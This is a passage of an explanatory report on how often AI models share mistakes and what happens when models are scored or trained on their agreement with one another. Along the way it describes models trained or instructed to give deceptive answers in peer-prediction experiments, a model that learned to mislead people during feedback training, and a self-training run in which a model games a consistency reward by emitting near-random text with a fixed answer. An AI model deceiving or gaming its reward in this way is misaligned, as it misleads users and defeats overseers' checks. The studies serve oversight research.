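Further assumptions can make the truth recoverable, and some are weaker than full independence. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* proposes asking everyone for a probability and asking some people what they expect the average probability to be. From their answers, the operator calculates what the average would be in each possible world and picks the world that best fits the actual average. The method works with more than two possible answers, and one version tolerates some error in what people believe about each other. In a test on the prices of 20 digital collectibles, it correctly classified 12 as low or high, while the surprisingly popular rule correctly classified 10. The difference was not statistically significant.

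The basic method requires that, given the truth, most people's signals are almost independent of any one person's. Its designers say this would be a poor assumption for political questions if everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources. The assumption also fails for the register. If the epidemiologists believe the register is always right, their expected average probability of success is 82% if the programme worked and 18% if it failed. When the register shows success, their actual average is 82%. This fits the first case perfectly, so the method gives "worked" as the answer even if the programme failed.

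*Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) shows that asking people how beliefs are distributed across the population can reveal both their prior and how their evidence relates to the possible answers. But the prior this reveals is the one they actually hold, which may contain the shared misconception.

A few informed forecasters are enough to detect a shared error if the operator knows who they are. Suppose the ministry knows that the two surveyors visited different households, never used the register and are equally skilled. Their agreement rate of 82% then implies that each is right 90% of the time. Since they agree with the register-readers 69.2% of the time, twice the readers' accuracy minus one is 0.384/0.8 = 0.48, which gives the correct accuracy of 74%. The same agreement rates were ambiguous without knowledge of how the surveyors worked, which the ministry can't learn from their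 answers.

Outside evidence can also detect a shared error. Della Penna and Reid show that a small set of labels known to be correct is enough to identify workers who follow a prejudice. They add that an operator who knows the prejudice can identify these workers without any correct labels. The ministry could do this by comparing the epidemiologists' answers with the register. It would find that the twenty reports add little information to the register, but it would need other evidence to find out whether the register was right.

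## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

In the register example, twenty people rely on one source. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may be in a similar position, because developers train them on overlapping text. Nobody can count shared mistakes on questions that never resolve, but exams with answer keys give some idea of how common such mistakes are.

### Counting identical wrong answers

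Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent, because both are usually right. Researchers therefore often look only at the questions both models get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked one at random would match a third of the time.

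*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%. Most of those questions have ten options, so chance agreement would have been 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

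When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer in about 60% of these cases, and two that are both one standard deviation more accurate do so in about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, a shared company about seven, and a shared base architecture about eight.

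The one-in-three baseline assumes that the wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers usually try to include a tempting one. If three-quarters of all wrong answers went to the most tempting option, two models would agree on about 60% of their joint errors even if they had nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they use the other 36 models' wrong answers to a question to estimate the chance that the pair would agree on it.

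That correction is useful for testing whether two models are unusually alike. It is less suitable for judging peer-based scores, because when every model tends to pick the same wrong option, it counts their agreement as chance. A score that rewards agreement will reward that option regardless of why the models chose it, so the uncorrected 60% is closer to the relevant figure here.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

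Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models have accuracies a and b on questions with k options, chance agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, while CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option, instead of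 only their final choices.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

The trend is easy to misread because agreement among errors can rise while the number of shared errors falls. On an exam with 100 four-option questions, for example, every model might give the same wrong answer to ten questions and make its other mistakes independently.

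| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes each makes | 40 | 15 |
| Questions both get wrong | 20 | 10.3 |
| Same wrong answer | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 67% | 98% |
| CAPA | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The stronger models share fewer mistakes, but shared mistakes make up two-thirds of their total, compared with one-third for the weaker models. If real models improve in this way, fewer shared errors would affect peer-based scores, but comparing models would reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors.

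### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 87% may not be directly comparable with the 60% from Helm. If it is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

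A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. This was ten percentage points above the average for the 15 models and better than eleven of them, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. If all 15 had been of average accuracy and made independent errors, voting would have reached about 98%, so the actual vote achieved less than half of the possible gain.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models choosing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. The 95 questions (31%) that all 15 models got right are more informative, because chance would produce far fewer.

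### How many votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of forecasters, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], turns the correlation between errors into the size of an equally reliable independent panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine models from seven companies. In one test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded each model's answer to each of 1,000 items as right or wrong, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were therefore worth

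9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

The cap at this correlation is 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task where models pick the more plausible of two explanations, and on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two replies to a prompt.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority vote | Best model | Vote expected with independent errors |
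|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Agreement among all nine models was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. On the first set of sentence pairs, they all gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one for independent errors.

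In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people from the human answers, and these were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people.

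Some of the correlation arises because certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli checked this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffling each model's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the correlation. But the items that are hard for AI models aren't necessarily the ones people disagree about, so this check could understate the effect of difficulty.

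### When every model fails

A correlation describes two models at a time, so correlations alone don't determine how often all the models in a group of three or more fail together. Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this is a standard mathematical fact. The small example below shows how much this can matter. Each group has three models, and each model is wrong on half of the questions.

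| Share of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are wrong | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly two are wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly one is wrong | 75% | 0% |
| None is wrong | 0% | 25% |
| A majority vote is right | 75% | 25% |

If the failures are spread evenly among the models, any two are both wrong on 25% of questions in each group, as independence would predict. Every correlation is therefore zero, and the effective number is three for both groups. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in group A and on none in group B. Voting still works much worse in group B, because two of its three models are wrong on most questions.

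Chen measured how often 67 AI models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems without answer options, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of AI models predicted 2.3%. The count is small, but the whole 95% confidence interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, is above the prediction.

One explanation is that every model fails on the same few problems. Suppose these make up 5% of all problems, and each model independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of problems, and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models never brings the shared failure rate below 5%, whereas a statistical model of the kind Chen used predicts that it will fall towards zero. In Chen's data, the gap between observed and predicted failures did widen as the group grew. There was no gap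 for two models, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction from a simpler version of the statistical model.

Multiple-choice exams can hide questions that no model can answer unaided. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model was right on every question, but without them, all the models failed the same ten questions (12.7%). Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since in a large group some model is likely to guess right. Chen's count includes cases where the models gave different wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often they agree on a wrong one.

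### Faulty questions and wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys could make exam results exaggerate how often models share errors. When a key is wrong, models that give the right answer all appear to make the same mistake, and this happens more often to accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models make mistakes independently. Among the questions where both are marked wrong, they will give the same answer 36% of the time if each model is right on 60% of questions, and 89% of the time if each is right on 95%. Wrong keys could therefore produce some of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, especially among the strongest models.

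Three specialists reviewed the Colombian exam's questions, but at least five of the ten hardest still had something wrong with them or with the test conditions. Two depended on a document that the models didn't receive, one was ambiguous, one involved a contested doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". However, at least one model missed each of 210 questions. If each counts equally towards the 87% figure, removing the ten hardest couldn't bring it below 86%.

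Kohli's results also suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On the 179 items in the first set where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. "Contradiction" was the right answer for 16.5% of items, but it was the wrong answer given in about half of the mistakes on items that all nine models got wrong. This may reflect a difference in interpretation, with the models using the word more loosely than most people do.

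Chen's mathematics result is more fragile. If the answer key were wrong for about ten of the 17 problems that every model failed, the excess over the prediction would roughly disappear. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 programming problems, where the grader runs each program on test cases instead of comparing it with an answer key. All 18 models failed the same five problems, about three times the number predicted from the correlations. Five is a small number, but misprinted answers can't explain these failures.

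### Asking the same model again

People sometimes ask a single model the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the cases where this fails. They recorded a model's standard answer to a question, then had the model answer it 15 more times with some randomness. If the standard answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called it a *self-consistent error*.

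On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This resembles the earlier example, in which stronger models make fewer scattered mistakes but still get the same ten questions wrong. Arbuzov similarly describes repeated answers from one judge as a lasting bias plus noise that changes each time, so asking again removes only the noise.

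Tan and colleagues also tested a method that flags an answer as doubtful when repeated attempts differ in meaning. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so random guessing would score 50%. The method scored between 82% and 92% on errors that varied across attempts, but only between 36% and 54% on self-consistent errors. The low scores are almost inevitable because self-consistent errors, by definition, have no variation to detect.

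Different models repeated each other's errors much less often. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is much lower than the overlap in the multiple-choice studies, partly because the test was much stricter. The second model had to get the question wrong, give the same wrong answer in its own words and repeat it every time. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, counted only questions that both models had missed, and the models had only a few wrong options to choose from.

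Numerical estimates are another exception. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the median came closer to the truth than any of them. On average, the median beat 68% of individual guesses. An earlier study of human crowds found a similar figure, 65%.

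### Forecasts of real events

There is much less evidence on forecasts than on exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the most direct measurement, based on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result. The paper cites earlier research that typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 in human crowds.

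These figures are hard to interpret, because forecasters can have highly correlated errors without sharing a false belief. A forecast's error is usually the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Suppose two forecasters predict the same coin tosses, and each reports 50%, give or take about 10 points of independent noise. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96, because both errors depend mostly on how the coin lands. A fairer comparison would have people and models forecast the same questions, so that the same outcomes affect both groups' errors.

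*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' probabilities for a win, a draw or a loss in football matches. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. Averaging the models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model, which scored between about 0.51 and 0.55. But good forecasters with the same information should agree. The best model, with access to outside information two hours before kick-off, scored 0.497, about the same as bookmakers' final odds (0.498). The models may have agreed mainly because they were all close to the best available forecast.

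The overlap also varies between models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) used questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in a group because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts.

Correlations can also miss a shared error. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined live trading recommendations from several models and found that when the models erred together, they tended to predict rising prices. A constant bias like this doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only whether errors rise and fall together.

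Many of these measurements also predate today's leading forecasting systems. On ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of forecasting on real questions, the leading systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Correlations measured between plain versions of older models such as GPT-4o may not apply to such systems.

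### Where the overlap comes from

Overlapping training text is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes. If a misconception is common in books and on websites, several developers' models may learn it. Tan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of self-consistent errors but didn't test it. Outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to do so.

Tieman and Markou provide some indirect evidence that shared mistakes reflect how models generate text in general. They compared the structure of models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the exams, by measuring how much better two replies compressed together than separately. Pairs of models with more similarly structured replies shared more wrong answers on all ten exams, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at about 0.2. Tieman and Markou suspect that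 models have become alike through their training data, architectures and development methods, and possibly through distillation.

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can pass on mistakes along with knowledge. The most striking pair in Kim and colleagues' data was a Google model and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, and exam answers can't show whether the cause was distillation, a common base model or something else. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit the effect of distillation, and still found that similarity rose with accuracy. Copying within a company is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, but a developer can also distil a competitor's model.

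Later stages of training probably contribute too. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that a different architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

The models had no internet access during the Colombian exam, so shared search results can't explain the overlap there. They could matter a great deal for forecasting, where most strong systems look up recent news. The review *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that bots using more search services tended to score higher in a Metaculus tournament (correlation 0.42). If those services return the same articles, the bots still share a source. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much the evidence overlaps as well as how much the models differ.

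## What happens when AI models are scored or trained on agreement?

Answer keys written by specialists are slow and expensive to produce, and nobody can write one for questions that are still unanswered. Some AI developers therefore compare a model's answers with other models' answers, or with its own repeated answers, and use agreement as a check or as a reward in training. Such a check can miss errors that the answers share. Training adds another problem, because it changes the model to earn more reward, whether or not its answers improve.

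### Agreement as a check

Suppose three models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, make independent mistakes and spread them evenly over the wrong options. When all three agree, they are right 99% of the time. *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. Four models each wrote about 100 doctoral-level probability questions, which the other three answered. All three chose the same answer for 74% of Gemini's questions, 73% of Claude's, 65% of GPT-4's and 50% of Llama's. Random guessing would produce full agreement on only 6%.

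Low agreement is a useful warning that a question may be badly worded, as some of the questions Llama wrote probably were, but high agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measured "reliability" by how often the majority matched the question writer's answer, which ranged from 67% of the time when Llama wrote the questions to 88% when Claude did. But the question writer is another language model, so an answer based on a mistake about probability that all four models share would count as reliable. They suggest comparing these measures with expert answers in future work.

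A fairly small number of shared misconceptions can make this check unreliable. Suppose the three models are still right 70% of the time, but all give the same wrong answer to one question in ten and make their other mistakes independently. When they agree, they are now right only 81% of the time.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether votes among models improve accuracy. They asked five open models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions and collected 25 answers per question from each model. They compared five ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. The table shows three of these methods, with results averaged across the individual models.

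| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 100 | 64% | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 20% | 19% | 16% | 19% |
| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 100 | 51% | 50% | 52% | 50% |

No method consistently beat a single answer. Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, didn't produce a consistent winner either.

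Some rows deserve more trust than others. On Com2Sense, a majority vote lowered the accuracy of three of the four models tested by more than 23 points. A drop that large is possible only if many of the wrong majorities were narrow, with at least a third of the answers right on average. Narrow majorities should often flip when a model answers again, yet only 1.5% of the Com2Sense majorities changed between two settings of the models' randomness. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the large drop may be a mistake in the analysis.

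Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are low partly because its creators kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. For yes-or-no questions, this selects cases where a typical model's answer is wrong. Newer models whose errors were independent of the older models' errors would still have scored about 50% or better on these questions. They scored 20%, which suggests that they repeat many of the older models' mistakes.

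The paper is inconsistent about how well the surprisingly popular rule did on this exam. An appendix reports large gains, but the main text reports that the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule was right only 20% of the time. The detailed results support the main text. Compared with a single answer, the rule changed the five models' accuracy by between −5 and +4 points, which is less than two questions out of 35.

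Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider forecasting the clearest test, because the events happened after the models' training data ended. But the individual answers were no better than chance, so the votes may have contained no information for any method to extract. The models also answered from memory, whereas today's best forecasting systems search for recent news. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

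In their most unusual experiment, they showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D for each, with no right answer. After correcting for each model's favourite letters, they found agreement as high as 0.35 between some pairs of models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If all four letters were equally popular, such a pair would match on 51% of strings instead of the 25% expected by chance. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this. Perhaps the models react similarly to particular characters in the string.

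In peer-based scoring, the strings play the same role as the length of a student's essay. Correlated agreement would give this pair a score of about 0.26 per string, more than it gave the outsider with the household survey.

### How much does one answer help to predict another?

Votes work only when answers are short enough to match. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. They use a scoring model, often much smaller than the models it scores, to estimate the probability that model B would write its answer. The scoring model then reads model A's answer to the same question and estimates the probability again. Model A receives

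ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability from 2% to 6%, A earns ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 1%, A loses 0.69. Each model's total is the sum of its scores against the others.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when everyone has the same prior, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. They define an honest answer as the model's own answer, so a sincere mistake counts as honest. If the scoring model accurately estimates how often the forecasters agree, the average score is the *mutual information* between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In the register example, an epidemiologist scored against a colleague would average 0.22, while the more accurate outsider would average 0.08.

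A second theorem drops the assumption of a common prior and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in large groups with varied priors. This protects against disagreements between models but doesn't help with a misconception they all start with.

The experiments on deception are encouraging. Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge. But the answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so a large majority of the answers were honest.

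Without such training, the scores track accuracy well in some subjects and badly in others. The table shows the correlations between average score and average accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

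Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could also explain the pattern. Models that make a calculation error can reach many different wrong answers, but models that are wrong about a state capital usually name the same large city. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but a negative correlation in general knowledge means that selecting answers by score in that area could produce worse answers.

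The choice of scoring model also matters. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a scoring model of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for good scores, but that doesn't explain why the correlation was negative with the larger model.

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of small scoring models by comparing them to weaker jurors. A capable juror can work out most of a defendant's answer alone, so an informant's testimony changes little. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so the difference between good and bad testimony is easier to see.

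One test changed how many of four participants were deceptive.

| Deceptive participants out of four | Scoring model with 7 billion parameters | Scoring model with 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| Two | Deceptive answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| Three | Deceptive answers score higher | Mixed results |

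With the larger scoring model, the method started to reward deception once half the group was deceptive, as expected of a score based on agreement. With the smaller scoring model, however, a participant generally scored higher by answering honestly than by switching to deception, even with three deceivers out of four.

In other tests, Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants or mixed models from different families, and small scoring models still resisted deception better than large ones. So the method does more than measure similarity to the majority. It is less clear what else it measures. When there is one honest and one deceptive participant, Bayes' rule implies that each answer raises the probability of the other by the same factor:

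P(B | A) / P(B) = P(A | B) / P(A).

A perfectly consistent scoring model would therefore give both participants the same score when it compares them only with each other. But in 34 of 36 pairings of scoring model and participant, the honest participant scored higher on clearly more than half of the questions. This part of the theory can't explain the difference, which may come from the wording of deceptive answers or from inconsistencies in small models' probabilities.

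Deception is only a stand-in for sincere error. A model instructed to deceive has to argue for a conclusion it wouldn't normally reach, and its answer may contain odd steps that make other answers harder to predict. Several deceptive models may also choose different lies. Models with a shared misconception make their usual arguments for the same wrong conclusion, and those arguments are likely to be predictable to a scoring model trained on similar text. Qiu and colleagues also found similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. This deception is more realistic, but it still isn't a false belief shared by the whole group.

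### Training on the majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used agreement as a training reward in *TTRL*. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to a question from one model and treats the most common answer as correct. The model receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches it and 0 for the rest. This is very close to output agreement, except that each answer is compared with the model's own other answers instead of with another participant's.

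The gains in mathematics were large. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The method didn't help every model on hard problems. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none after.

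Training a model to agree with its own most common answers can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. If the model starts with a 60% chance of giving a particular answer, that chance rises to 92% after three rounds, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model becomes more consistent in both cases, and its average accuracy improves if the majority answer is right on more questions than it is wrong.

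In this calculation, training could never produce a model more accurate than its original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that real models can exceed that limit, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. Learning from one problem can help a model with others, so its later votes provide better labels.

Zuo and colleagues also ask why training worked on AIME, where the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start. They found that 92% of the rewards were still correct. When the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets no reward, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose 10% of a model's attempts give the right answer, 17% give the most common wrong answer, and the other 73% are scattered among different wrong answers. The most common wrong answer becomes the label, but the scattered answers correctly get no reward, so 73% of the rewards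 are right.

Lucky hits become rare when the model has a firm misconception. If 80% of attempts give the same wrong answer and 10% give the right one, only the remaining 10%, which give other wrong answers, are scored correctly. In both this case and the earlier one, the only answer that earns a reward is wrong. Lucky hits discourage scattered mistakes, but they don't direct the model to the right answer on that problem.

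Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem. On problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of its wrong attempts on the MATH benchmark and 20–63% on AIME. So even for other mathematics problems, we can't assume that wrong answers will be as scattered as they were on AIME, where the scatter helped.

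#### From agreement to a stock answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied longer runs of similar training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. Early in training, it improved about as fast as a model trained with correct answers. Its accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training.

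On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. It earned the full reward because its answers matched one another.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the training problems was enough.
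- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. This made training stable, with similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. Choosing the problems with the largest majorities worked without any correct answers.

The first remedy uses ground truth. The other two reduce the incentive to drift towards a stock answer but don't correct a mistaken majority. Fixed labels preserve the original model's popular mistakes, and a firm misconception can look like an easy problem because the model nearly always gives the same answer. Scoring by correlated agreement would also make a stock answer worthless, but not correct a mistaken majority.

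The collapse is easy to see by looking at the answers, but a common mistake on one problem is much harder to notice because the answer may look normal.

#### Later attempts to make the vote safer

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. One is sampling noise, where the model usually gives the right answer but an unlucky sample has a wrong majority. The other is that the model's most likely answer is wrong. The table shows the difference for a question with two possible answers.

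| Answers sampled | Majority right, if the model is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if the model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Taking more samples fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. If the model is right with probability r, Wang and colleagues show that the chance of a sample of m answers missing the model's most likely answer is at most exp[−2m(r − ½)²], which shrinks quickly as m grows. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. They note that identifying a wrong majority generally takes outside information, which is consistent with the earlier argument about two worlds.

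They therefore address only the noise. Their method makes smaller changes to the model when its votes are divided, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. By design, it allows the largest changes when the vote is decisive, even if the votes agree because of a misconception.

Several other methods try to make better use of the model's own answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its training signal from a different view of the data or from a partly separate version of the model, which reduces collapse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the vote passes a strict test, and penalises unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding the losing answers, since one of them may be right.

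These changes can help when at least one attempt is right and the wrong majority is weak. A strict test for consensus does not protect against a strong wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that case more directly. It describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. It uses external tools to check answers before they count, so the improvement depends on evidence from outside the vote.

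### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reward consistency across questions instead of agreement on one question. Their method gives a model a set of claims without labels and searches for a way to mark each one true or false. It looks for labels that are *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model could guess each label from all the others. If D is the whole labelled set, the score is

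α × Σᵢ ln P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

The number α sets how much predictability counts toward the score. Marking everything "true" would make the labels very predictable, so the score subtracts points for simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem true. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time and mostly keeps changes that improve the score. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the resulting labels.

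Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for arithmetic word problems and for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. For judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from crowd workers. When models had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, they reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their results, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and had a co-author repeat the work with separate code.

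They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels for the task. A separate reward model scored its replies about the same on average as those of a version trained with human labels. The assistant trained without them did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence here that a model can tell a popular error from the truth without an answer key. But its misconceptions are well known, and a model's training data probably contains both the false claims and their corrections. The benchmark has also been public since 2021, so some models may have seen its answers. A model would have neither advantage with a misconception that nobody has noticed.

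*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and favours sets of answers that are likely under that prior, which discourages arbitrary answers that merely fit a few examples. The method still relies on supervision indirectly, because the prior comes from a huge amount of human text. Favouring answers that fit this text can improve accuracy on subjects where the text is mostly right, but a mistake that most of the text repeats will also be favoured.

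Wen and colleagues demonstrated a related limit with a deliberately impossible task. They always counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model did not already associate quality with the sun. The method finds a pattern that fits the model's existing associations, which may not be the pattern the operator wants.

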